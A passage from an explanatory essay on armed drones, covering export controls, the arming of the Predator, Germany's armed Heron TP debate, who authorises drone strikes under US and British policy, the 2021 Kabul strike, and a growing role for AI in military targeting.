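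The Missile Technology Control Regime's rules on buyers' promises matter more for a drone with engagement disabled. Before a government exports an item that could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, it should obtain assurances that the buyer will use the item only for its stated purpose and will not modify it without consent. If the stated purpose is surveillance, a buyer who arms the drone breaks that promise. American law also restricts how buyers may use American weapons, and officials from the State and Commerce Departments check how buyers use them. Such promises prevent firing only as long as the buyer cares about the seller's goodwill, spare parts and future sales.

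The United States has tried since 2017 to make large drones easier to sell. In March 2018 it proposed that the regime treat some drones below a certain speed as Category II, and in April the first Trump administration replaced the Obama administration's 2015 export policy with its own. The other members did not agree to the proposal, and after two years of talks the White House acted alone, according to *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 24 July 2020 it announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* gives as examples the Predator, its larger successor the Reaper, and the Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft. The original Predator's top speed is about 220 km/h, well below the limit. The Biden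 administration kept the policy.

The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone requests case by case, much as it does requests for crewed fighters. According to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025), the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers and would help buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and countries in Eastern Europe. An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States wanted to be the leading supplier of drones and not leave the market to Turkey and China.

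In both 2020 and 2025 the administration judged drones by their speed or their similarity to fighters, not by whether they carried weapons. The comparison with fighters probably matters most for arming, because countries buy fighters expecting to arm them, and a government that reviews a Reaper like an F-16 has less reason to insist on selling it only for surveillance. How far Washington will go is unclear. The Washington Institute (2025), a think tank that supported reform, noted that the administration had given no clear principles on which drones it would sell to whom. Kuramitsu (2025) points out in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that the administration was also still withholding large drones from Ukraine, for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

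Critics of these changes worry more about missiles than about armed drones. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could later justify looser rules for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. As a counterpoint, the Congressional Research Service cites two reports, from 2014 and 2018, in which RAND played down the risk of someone turning drones into cruise missiles.

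Supporters of the changes argue that American refusals only send buyers to other suppliers, and there is some evidence for this. At least 20 countries had armed drones by 2021, according to *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Ukraine and Azerbaijan got theirs from Turkey. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service lists only France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom, all members of the regime, as recipients of Category I drones from the United States.

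### Arming the Predator

The Predator became an armed aircraft in stages, and in the first it marked targets for other aircraft to bomb. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, controllers in Italy could see Serbian vehicles on the Predator's video but struggled to direct pilots to them by describing hills and buildings over the radio. In April the Air Force gave Big Safari, its office for buying equipment quickly, three weeks to fit the drone with a laser designator, which marks a target with a spot that a bomb can home in on. On 2 June a Predator's sensor operator tracked a Serbian military vehicle until it entered a building, then marked the building for an A-10 attack jet, which bombed it.

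An unarmed drone had picked out the target for another aircraft. After the war, Air Combat Command, which ran the Predators, removed the laser turrets and stored them because the aircraft's official requirements did not include them. General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser while commanding American air forces in Europe, was furious when he found out. By then he headed Air Combat Command, and on 21 June 2000 he ordered Big Safari to arm the Predator.

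Jumper's staff had offered him two new weapons, a small guided bomb and a small cruise missile, but neither would be ready for production for at least six years. The third option was the Hellfire, a 100-pound laser-guided missile that Army helicopters used against tanks. It was available immediately, and the staff estimated that fitting it would cost $485,000. To speed up the work, Jumper later raised the budget to $3 million, about the price of one Predator according to the 9/11 Commission.

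The engineering was still difficult. A spring in the Hellfire's launch rail holds the missile until its motor pushes with enough force, normally 600 pounds. That much force might have torn off the Predator's wing, so the engineers had to reduce it to about 235 pounds. They also designed new ribs and brackets for the wings, calculated whether the rocket's exhaust would scorch the tail, and adapted the missile's software. The Predator also normally flew at about 15,000 feet, while helicopters fire the Hellfire from below 2,000.

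Getting permission to arm the Predator took longer than some of the engineering. Air Force lawyers stopped all hands-on work for ten days until congressional leaders approved the project as a new use of public money. A Pentagon committee also had to decide whether an armed Predator would violate the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, including cruise missiles. Like a cruise missile, an armed Predator would be an uncrewed aircraft carrying a warhead, and it would take off from the ground, but it would fly home afterwards.

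The worry had a precedent. In the 1970s the United States tested weapons on an earlier family of drones, the BGM-34. One version, the BGM-34C, would have counted towards the American limit on cruise missiles under the SALT II arms treaty of 1979. Barrie and colleagues write that this, together with an unwieldy launch and recovery system, ended the programme, and that the United States did not arm a drone again for 20 years.

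While the committee deliberated over the treaty, Big Safari could not attach a missile to a complete Predator. The engineers instead took the wings off one, propped them on sawhorses, and ran wires from a missile on the wing to the computer in the fuselage. By 17 October they had done all they could. The approval arrived on 22 December, and work resumed on 2 January 2001. The first live shot from the air took place on 21 February, so the remaining work took less time than the wait. A new sensor turret, not due until mid-December, also contributed to the delay.

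The Predator tests began with inert missiles and moved to live ones, as the Fury's did 25 years later. On 23 January the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a small mountain in California and fired an inert Hellfire, which hit a tank three miles away. On 16 February a Predator fired an inert Hellfire in flight, and five days later it fired a live one. In May the team fired from altitudes up to 15,000 feet.

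By then the CIA wanted to use the drone to kill Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. To test the missile, it paid for a copy of the kind of mud-brick building he lived in. The missile punched through the wall and buried itself in the ground, and would probably have spared anyone not very close to the explosion. It was an anti-tank weapon, so the engineers started looking for ways to make it throw out fragments. The 9/11 Commission also found that, in the configuration the Air Force planned until mid-2001, the missile could not have hit a moving vehicle.

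### Who would fire it

Jumper announced his plan to arm the Predator on 1 May 2000, when using even the unarmed drone to look for bin Laden was still only a proposal. For this reason, Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* disputes the common later account that the armed drone was a product of that hunt. On 7 September that year, an unarmed Predator filmed a tall man in white near Kandahar, in Afghanistan, and another flight saw him again on 28 September. Intelligence analysts concluded that he was probably bin Laden. Submarines were supposed to attack him with cruise missiles, but according to Whittle none was in position.

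An armed drone would remove that delay, but officials then had to settle who would operate it. The 9/11 Commission describes doubts within both the CIA and the Air Force, and disagreements over money as well as authority, although the dispute is often seen as a quarrel between the two. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, thought the CIA should pay if it lost a Predator, and the CIA disagreed. George Tenet, the CIA's director, doubted that he should be operating such a weapon at all. He asked what the chain of command would be, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military command. When two of his senior officials said either of them would be happy to pull the trigger, Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority.

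On 1 August 2001 a committee of deputy department heads concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden or one of his deputies with a Predator, as an act of self-defence. The committee left open who would pay, who would authorise a strike and who would fire, and the Defense Department's representatives took no position. Their superiors discussed these questions on 4 September but did not settle which agency should have the authority. They agreed that the United States needed an armed Predator, but that the aircraft was not ready.

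The commission judged that these arguments had little effect on when the armed aircraft was ready, because that depended on the engineers. But the prospect of a weapon did affect surveillance. Cofer Black, head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, argued against resuming unarmed flights over Afghanistan in 2001. He feared that the Taliban would shoot down a Predator and show the wreck on television, and that the programme would end before the armed version was ready. The White House accepted his and the Pentagon's position, and so went months without the pictures that had impressed officials the year before. At the 4 September meeting, senior officials agreed to resume unarmed missions.

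Three days after the attacks of 11 September, Big Safari's team was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators. On 7 October a crew in a ground station in the car park of CIA headquarters in Virginia fired the Predator's first missile in combat, on the orders of the general commanding the war. It destroyed a vehicle near a compound to which the crew had followed Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, and killed two men, presumably his bodyguards.

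### Germany's eight years

Germany's Heron TP drone could carry weapons long before parliament agreed to arm it. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, held a public hearing on armed drones in 2014. At the time, German crews were flying the unarmed Heron 1, which the Bundeswehr used in Afghanistan and Mali. In 2016 the defence ministry decided to lease the larger Heron TP, the successor to the Heron 1.

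The contract followed in June 2018. Shephard Media's *Germany agrees to lease Israeli-made UAS* reports that Germany would lease five aircraft for nine years at $600 million, with Airbus providing maintenance and operational support. The drones could carry missiles, but according to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*, the lease allowed Germany to use them only for unarmed reconnaissance.

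The Social Democrats, the junior partner in Angela Merkel's coalition, were the main obstacle to arming Germany's drones. In a July 2020 report to parliament, the defence ministry argued that armed drones would make German soldiers and their partners safer, let them react faster, and could also help protect local civilians (BMVg 2020). In reply to questions from the public, ministry officials said that specific rules of engagement would govern any strike and that a legal adviser would take part in the decision. They added that the Bundeswehr had no plan to fly armed missions abroad from bases in Germany, because crews should be close to the troops who need them.

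The Social Democrats did not support arming the Heron TP. In December 2020 the liberal FDP (2020), then in opposition, tabled a motion to arm it quickly. According to the motion, the government would have to change its agreement with Israel's defence ministry and its service contract with Airbus, so even a majority in favour could not have armed the drone without the consent of both.

The parties that formed Germany's new government after the 2021 election included armed drones in their coalition agreement. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and on 6 April the Bundestag's budget committee approved the purchase of 140 missiles. AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) puts the cost at €152.6 million, with 60 missiles for training and 80 for operations.

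That is nearly €1.1 million per missile, but the sum also covers training and maintenance. Janes' *Germany to arm UAVs* (2022) converts a rounded total of €150 million to about $164 million, which is 27% of the price of the lease. Arming the drones therefore cost much less than leasing another fleet, but far more than a few missiles and some wiring would have.

Overt Defense (2022) lists the conditions parliament attached. International law, the constitution and the Bundestag's mandate for each mission limit any use of the weapons, and the mandate can specify the area and the equipment. The guiding principle is the protection of soldiers. Operators must be stationed in the region where the drone flies, which rules out the American practice of operating drones from another continent. The resolution also required the government to write binding principles for armed drones, for the defence and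 foreign affairs committees to approve. Germany removed the contractual block, but parliament must still explicitly approve the missiles before anyone may use them.

Putting the decision into practice has been slow. In December 2022 the German government told parliament that all the leased aircraft could carry weapons and that it expected a first armed capability in mid-2024 (Bundesregierung, *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*). After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Germany temporarily returned its leased drones to the Israeli air force. Flight training for German crews at Tel Nof, an Israeli base, did not resume until April 2025, according to *Bundeswehr buys more huge strike drones from Israel and transfers training to Germany* (2025). The crews also do their firing training in Israel, so it is hard to see how they could have met the original date.

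The public record does not make clear whether a German Heron TP can fire today. *Heron TP in Israel* (2022) reported that the government was keeping all details of the weapons secret. Public descriptions since then have concerned surveillance. In September 2025 the budget committee approved more Heron TPs, which Defense Mirror's *Germany Approves Procurement of Patriot Missiles, Israeli Heron TP Drones* (2025) lists as surveillance drones. Militarnyi's *Germany Plans to Buy Israeli Heron TP Drones* had described a plan to buy three aircraft for €25 million. That would bring the fleet to eight, with six in northern Germany and two at Tel Nof. When the type flew at the Berlin air show in June 2026, Jennings (2026), in *ILA 2026*, called it an intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance aircraft. Its sensor turret includes a laser designator, so even without missiles it has the equipment to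 mark targets for other aircraft, as the Predator did over Kosovo.

Its successor should be the Eurodrone, a larger aircraft that several European countries are developing together. In 2022 the government expected to have 21 in operation in 2032 and to ask parliament to approve their weapons in 2027 or 2028. Procurement of other armed drones has moved faster. In February 2026 the same budget committee that had approved the 140 missiles approved €540 million for one-way attack drones. dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) reports that the Bundeswehr plans to buy tens of thousands in all. These drones have built-in warheads, so the government cannot buy them unarmed and debate arming them later.

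### Does an armed drone make force easier to use?

Supporters of arming drones, such as the German ministry, say that a drone already watching over a patrol should be able to defend it. Opponents answer that governments will use force more readily when none of their own people are at risk, which is known as the threshold argument. Simple algebra shows that the two claims are closer than they sound.

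Let B be what a government expects to gain from an attack, and C the expense and harm it expects with any aircraft, including harm to civilians and to its own reputation. Let p be the chance of losing a crew, and L the weight the government gives to such a loss. The attack looks worthwhile with a crewed aircraft when B is greater than C + pL, and with a drone when B is greater than C. If C is 10, p is 2% and L is 500, then pL is also 10, and attacks with a gain between 10 and 20 look worthwhile only with a drone.

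Some attacks in that band rescue soldiers whom a government would otherwise have left to fight their way out, and others kill people it would otherwise have left alone. The algebra is the same for both, so the argument is about which kind would be more common. The ministry's point about civilians doesn't settle it either, because if a drone can watch for longer and strike more precisely, C also falls and still more attacks become worth ordering.

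There is little evidence on whether armed drones make governments more willing to use force. Barrie and colleagues list this among the public's concerns but don't test it. Simply comparing countries with and without armed drones would be misleading, because governments that expect to fight are more likely to buy them. A better study would follow the same countries before and after they armed their drones, and compare them with similar countries that considered doing so but didn't. Germany's long delay in arming its drones would make it a useful comparison.

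When Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, both sides made little use of crewed combat aircraft, partly because each had few and faced the other's air defences, and probably also because Turkish and Russian fighters were based nearby. Barrie and colleagues note that these constraints did not hold back the use of drones. At least 22 drones were destroyed and four captured, most of them apparently Azerbaijani. Losing that many crewed aircraft would have meant dead or captured pilots, which supports the claim that governments will send drones where they would not send people. But the war is weak evidence that drones made Azerbaijan more willing to start it, because it followed months of tension and several clashes, and opened with a ground offensive.

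The American case in 2000 and 2001 gives mixed support to the threshold argument. Losing a drone was politically risky even with nobody aboard. Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, worried that a Predator shot down over Afghanistan would be a "bonanza" for bin Laden, and Black's similar fear kept the aircraft away for months. Danger to pilots was not the main obstacle to a strike, since submarines could have fired cruise missiles without endangering any. The armed Predator offered speed and a weapon small enough for a single house. President Bush later told the 9/11 Commission that before the attacks there had been an appetite in the government for killing bin Laden but not for war. An armed drone suited that appetite, as the threshold argument predicts. Yet the officials who had the option within reach in the summer of 2001 argued over authority and money, and the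 first strike came only after the September 11 attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people.

The argument that arming drones protects troops also has a gap, because an unarmed drone can already help them if it can guide another weapon. Besides the bombing in Kosovo, Whittle describes how Big Safari fitted American AC-130 gunships with receivers for the Predator's video in November 2001. Enemy fighters had been hearing the gunships' engines and scattering before the crews could aim. With the video, the crews could work out their shots before they came within earshot, which they said made them far more effective. A missile on the drone matters most when no other aircraft or artillery is close enough to help in time. To judge the value of arming the Heron TP, the Bundestag most needed to know how often German patrols were in that position.

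The answer also depends on the enemy's air defences. The Heron TP debate grew out of missions like those in Afghanistan and Mali, against opponents with little air defence. Barrie and colleagues warn that drones designed for such missions are far less suited to a war between states, in which an enemy would contest the airspace. The German government says it does not plan to equip the Eurodrone with systems to defend it against enemy attack, but it expects the aircraft to support ground troops in defence of Germany and its allies. In such a war, the drone might be destroyed before it could protect them.

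## Who may order a drone to fire

In the summer of 2001 George Tenet wanted to know who would take the Predator's shot and under what chain of command. For drones that the military operates, the answer has since become routine. A commander usually decides whether a Reaper attacks, rather than either member of its two-person crew, who are both on the ground. The commander relies on what perhaps a dozen other people report, and several of those people can stop the attack.

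### The people in one strike

Suppose a Reaper is following the truck for an infantry company a few kilometres down the road. An analyst thinks the truck is carrying rockets, and the company asks for a strike.

The intelligence staff must identify the truck. One of them, the mission intelligence coordinator, works with the crew, while others watch the same video from a centre that may be on another continent. They compare the video with earlier footage, intercepted calls and reports from people on the ground to work out who loaded the truck and who is inside. They also check for civilians, such as people living in houses along the road ahead. They cannot approve a strike, but approval depends on their identification, and the strike normally stops if they withdraw that identification.

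When the commander approves an attack on a truck, the sensor operator must be sure that the camera is still on that truck. If it drives under some trees and two trucks come out, the crew has to identify the target again. The operator also aims the laser that guides the missile, and so has the last chance to prevent a death. A Hellfire missile can take up to about half a minute to arrive. If a child walks into the picture early in the flight, the operator can move the laser spot to empty ground and the missile will follow it. In the last few seconds, the missile can no longer turn far enough.

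The pilot checks that the missile has a clear path and that the clearance to fire is for this target, then gives release consent. A pilot may refuse to fire if something looks wrong, and must refuse an order that is clearly unlawful.

When friendly troops are near, a ground controller, whom the US military calls a joint terminal attack controller, also takes part. The controller must know where the friendly units are. He or she gives the crew the target's position and description and has them read back the critical details before clearing them to fire. When a strike is far from any friendly troops, an operations centre gives the clearance instead.

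In that centre a legal adviser, usually a military lawyer, considers whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the attack is proportionate. Under the law of war, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the commander expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Another specialist estimates the harm from the size of the warhead, the nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be in them. If the estimate is too high, the staff may suggest using a smaller weapon or waiting until the truck has left the village. The lawyer only advises, so a commander can go ahead against the advice, though most would be reluctant to because they might have to justify the decision afterwards.

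The approving commander needs to be satisfied about the target's identity, the risk of civilian harm and compliance with the rules of engagement. Approval often carries conditions, for example that a targeted truck is still alone and has passed the last house. During the final minutes, anyone on the radio who sees a danger can call an abort, and the crew is supposed to break off before asking why.

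### How a commander gets the authority, and loses it

Rules of engagement cannot permit what the law of war forbids, but they are often stricter. They generally allow crews to fire on two grounds. If a government has declared an enemy force hostile, crews may attack its members and vehicles because they belong to that force, so an army truck could be a target even while parked. Otherwise the crew must base the attack on conduct, such as somebody firing at troops or clearly preparing to. A farmer's pickup, for example, could be a target only because of what the people in it were doing.

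The rules also reserve some decisions for senior people. A colonel might be allowed to approve a strike on a truck on an open road, while a strike on the same truck beside a mosque would need a general's approval. A superior who delegates firing authority remains responsible for how subordinates use it, and can limit it by place, time or type of target. Subordinates may usually tighten those limits but not loosen them. The authority lasts until it expires, a condition is no longer met or the superior withdraws it.

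Withdrawing permission to fire requires only a message, but the message has to arrive. A Reaper crew on the radio will get it within seconds, but a drone in configuration (d), searching a stretch of road out of contact, will not. The drone's permission state stays as it was at take-off, even if its commander has since lost firing authority or changed their mind.

### Weapons hold, weapons tight and weapons free

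In air defence, an order can change what a crew may shoot at while the equipment stays the same. Aircraft and missiles approach too fast for a commander to consider each one, so the air defence commander sets a general rule in advance. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may also fire at aircraft positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

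| Order | An aircraft nobody can identify, not attacking | A confirmed enemy aircraft, not attacking the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | May not fire | May not fire without a specific order |
| Weapons tight | May not fire | May fire |
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire |

The commander can set different orders for different areas or kinds of aircraft, such as "tight" for aeroplanes and "free" for small drones, and can change them by radio. A tight order allows fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, while a free order allows fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly. An airliner with a broken transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, is therefore in danger only under a free order.

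For a drone like the Fury, which fires air-to-air missiles, a change from weapons hold to weapons free could turn a patrol that may shoot at nothing into one that may shoot at every unknown aircraft ahead of it. If a person still approves each shot, that person applies the new order, but if software applies it, whoever sends the order is changing the drone's permission state.

Crews may fire in self-defence under all three orders, but they can misjudge when it is needed. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired to protect themselves.

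### Strikes outside declared war zones

In a war, officers in the field usually have the authority to order a strike. Strikes in countries where the United States is not openly at war carry more political risk, and since 2013 presidents have written separate policies for them. These policies also cover crewed aircraft and ground raids.

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set President Obama's policy for operations outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities". The department that proposed a target was the first to judge whether it was lawful. According to PBS, the target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and the policy required near certainty that the target was present and that no noncombatant would be killed or injured.

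Under a rule quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, a proposed strike went to Obama for a decision only if the target was an American, or if department heads disagreed and the one proposing the strike still wanted it. Otherwise, that department head could approve the strike after a deputy national security adviser told them that the President knew of the plan.

The first Trump administration replaced this with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Departments now proposed "operating principles", which could cover a single operation or a persistent campaign. Each proposal had to state how far down the department could delegate approval, how many strikes to expect and how long the permission should last. Lawyers reviewed every proposal. The President had to approve a proposal if it added a terrorist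 group not previously approved, and in some other cases, which are partly redacted. Once the principles were in place, an officer at the stated level could order strikes under them without asking Washington for approval each time.

The test of threat also became looser. In 2013 a target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat. In 2017 a lawful target only had to be from a group that posed such a threat or was engaged in ongoing hostilities against the United States. The near-certainty rule for noncombatants remained, but a department could propose exceptions. The standard for certainty that the target is present is redacted in the released text.

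In October 2022, President Biden replaced the 2017 rules with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which moved decisions back to a higher level. The President approved a plan for each country, each named person whom a department could kill, and each exception. Departments had to report within 48 hours of an operation and again within seven days, whereas the 2017 rules had allowed 14 days.

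| | 2013 | 2017, and again since January 2025 | October 2022 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the President had to approve | American targets, and cases where department heads disagreed | New terrorist groups, and some cases that remain secret | Country plans, named targets and exceptions |
| Who could approve a strike otherwise | The head of the department proposing it | Whoever held the delegated level of approval | The department, within its country plan and list of names |
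| Who had to pose the threat | The target | The target's group | The target |
| Noncombatants | Near certainty of no deaths or injuries | The same, with possible exceptions | The same, with exceptions only from the President |

The 2017 and 2022 rules set strict approval requirements for planned strikes but exempted self-defence. This was a large exception in practice, because an officer who could describe a strike as defensive did not need that approval. The 2022 memorandum let departments defend American personnel and foreign partners under attack without using its procedures. In Somalia, International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expected US Africa Command to go on defending Somali troops from the air without asking the President. It found that some of these strikes looked more like air support for Somali offensives, and that "defensive" may at times have been a pretext. The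 list of approved targets was also already fairly long.

On 30 January 2025 President Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum and restored the 2017 rules. In February, at a meeting with Africa Command in Germany, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that further eased constraints and White House oversight, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. An official told Air Force Times that military leaders had found the previous administration's involvement excessive and too slow for targets that soon move on (*Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, 2025). The 2017 rules were still the framework when the administration sent Congress the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which covers changes made during 2025.

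A president who delegates the authority to strike can still order strikes himself. According to a post reproduced in The War Zone's *Rapid strike on smuggling ship off Africa highlights increased authorities*, Trump ordered an attack on the Islamic State in Somalia within days of the change. He also ordered the strikes on alleged drug traffickers in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that began in September 2025. For those, the administration relies on the President's constitutional powers and a claim of self-defence, not on the 2001 law against al-Qaeda that covers many other strikes. Under the 2017 text, a president may authorise action inconsistent with it. These policies therefore bind officials below the President, and they give nobody outside the government a right to enforce them.

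American strikes have become far more frequent since the change. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 strikes in Somalia during Biden's four years, about one a month, and at least 207 in Trump's second term by July 2026, nearly twelve a month. The looser rules probably made this easier, but the administration also chose to fight harder, first against the Islamic State and then against al-Shabaab. Separating the two effects would require knowing how many of commanders' proposed strikes the Biden White House turned down, which is not public.

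### Britain's ministers

British drone crews follow the same kind of rules of engagement as other British aircrews. When they fly in a coalition, a British officer can refuse a mission that would break British rules, a power often called the "red card". Ministers approved the most sensitive strike Britain has acknowledged. On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State, in Syria, where parliament had not yet approved military action. Prime Minister David Cameron told the House of Commons in September that senior ministers had agreed the armed forces should act if they got the chance, that the Attorney General had found a clear legal basis, and that the defence secretary had authorised the operation.

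The American rules of 2013 would also have sent a citizen's case to the president, but Britain had no published procedure setting out when ministers must decide. In 2016 parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pressed the government to clarify its policy. A later British case shows the limits of approval at any level. In March 2018 a Reaper crew fired at three Islamic State fighters in Syria and killed a civilian who rode into the area on a motorbike at the last moment. Ministers could not have foreseen him, and by the time the crew could see him it was too late to steer the missile away.

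### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla.

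The team directing the drones followed one such car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The team saw him stop near a building they associated with the Islamic State, and saw men load containers they took for explosives. The containers almost certainly held water. The Pentagon at first said it had prevented an attack, but on 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, admitted that the strike was a mistake. He described the strike as self-defence, the category that the presidential rules leave to commanders.

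Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported on the strike in November. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought somebody watching live could easily have missed it. He blamed a series of errors, including confirmation bias and communication failures, but found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon did not discipline anyone.

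People watched the target, judged it and approved the shot, so the strike is strong evidence that human approval alone does not prevent a disaster. Eight hours of watching did not help, because a team that already suspects a driver has more events to misread the longer it watches. In an invented example, the chance that this Corolla belongs to the attackers is 1% at the start. The team then sees four ambiguous events, such as a stop at a suspicious address, each twice as likely if the driver is an attacker as if he is an aid worker. The chance rises to about 14%. But if the team's suspicion leads it to treat each event as ten times as likely for an attacker, its estimate after the same four events is 99%.

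More approvers would not have helped much if they had all relied on the same tip and the same video. The engineers' point about barriers that share a cause of failure applies to people as well. Said's recommendations for preventing this included assigning someone to challenge the team's conclusion and improving how the people involved shared information.

The Kabul case cannot show how often approval fails, because a family killed in a city attracts reporters, while nobody outside hears of it when a lawyer or an analyst stops a strike. Approval also helped after the Kabul strike by leaving identifiable people for Said to question, a record of what they had believed, and a general who had to answer for them.

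### A larger role for software

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had changed its targeting doctrine two months earlier without announcing it. The article, which NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the chapter, systems in which a person initiates an action are expected to give way to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018.

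The change matters for firing authority because a commander who only monitors is "on the loop", and the real decision to attack comes earlier, when somebody switches the system on. However, "actions" could also mean moving a camera or requesting a satellite image, and it is unclear from the quoted passages which actions the writers mean.

A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That can be true of current practice even though the new doctrine chapter describes later practice. Weapons are approved through reviews under Directive 3000.09, not through doctrine. The chapter also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement whatever tools they use.

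David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Even in a supporting role, software can reduce the number of people involved. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a program that brings targeting data together, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of the other 1,980 would have been moving data between systems, but some could have noticed that a target looked wrong.

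Software could also supply the independent check that was missing in Kabul. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon was investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public maps could flag such anomalies for a person to review. This would not have prevented the strike on Ahmadi's car, but it might prevent one on a school if the flag reaches somebody with the time and authority to stop the strike.

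### Would the Autonomous Warfare Command give the orders?

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in today's US forces. Officials have mostly described it as a supplier of autonomous weapons, though its name suggests a headquarters that would send them into battle. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, wrote that it would build autonomous and robotic systems and provide them across the armed forces. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), Hegseth presented it as a remedy for a buying system that cannot keep up with the battlefield.

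The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Agincourt, the project Hegseth set up to prepare for it, aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A 30 November memo from the project's leaders that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* describes the mission as integrating the armed forces and industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems and "deliver persistent combat power". That last phrase could mean supplying drones to others or flying them.

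Hegseth wants the new command to have budget and buying powers like those of Special Operations Command, which trains and equips special forces. Under American law, the commander responsible for a region controls special forces missions there unless the President or the defence secretary decides otherwise. If the new command followed that model, Africa Command would authorise a drone to fire over Somalia, whoever had bought it. But a president or secretary could give the new command missions of its own with a single order.

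How much say Congress will have is unclear. According to National Law Review, the President can create such a command under existing law and notify Congress afterwards, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special buying powers may require legislation. Vincent, however, reports that a new command needs authorisation in law. According to the Agincourt memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not legislate. A rival Senate proposal for a robotic systems command would include authority over operational testing but less power over purchasing.

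Testing could blur the line between supplying drones and firing them. Hegseth wants to try autonomous systems in exercises and, where possible, in combat, then expand the ones that work. National Law Review expects a separate joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. In a combat trial, the regional commander would presumably approve the attack, but engineers would want the drones to fire so they could learn from the results, and they might adjust the software between missions. The new command could also set the defaults, including which targets the software may propose and how soon a jammed drone regains permission to engage. Regional commanders would then have authority to fire drones whose limits the new command had set. Senators can ask about that division when they consider the first commander, whom the Pentagon plans to nominate by 7 January 2027.

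## What must be reviewed before a weapon is allowed to fire

Before a commander orders a drone strike, somebody should have checked that the missile will not launch by accident, that the weapon is lawful, and that an ordinary crew can use it properly against an enemy who is trying to fool them. In the United States, weapon safety boards, lawyers and testers do these checks. Under Directive 3000.09, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must also approve some weapons.

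The required reviews depend on what the drone can do and what its owners want to change. Suppose the US Air Force fits a laser-guided missile to its unarmed drone from configuration (a), and a few years later adds software that can choose trucks to attack.

### Adding a missile

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the drone while it carries only a camera, and lawyers have no weapon to review. Once the Air Force plans to arm it, safety engineers have to examine the drone and the missile together, even if both have been in service for years. A missile that is safe on a helicopter may not be safe under the wing of a drone, where it might spend 20 hours in the cold next to a satellite transmitter.

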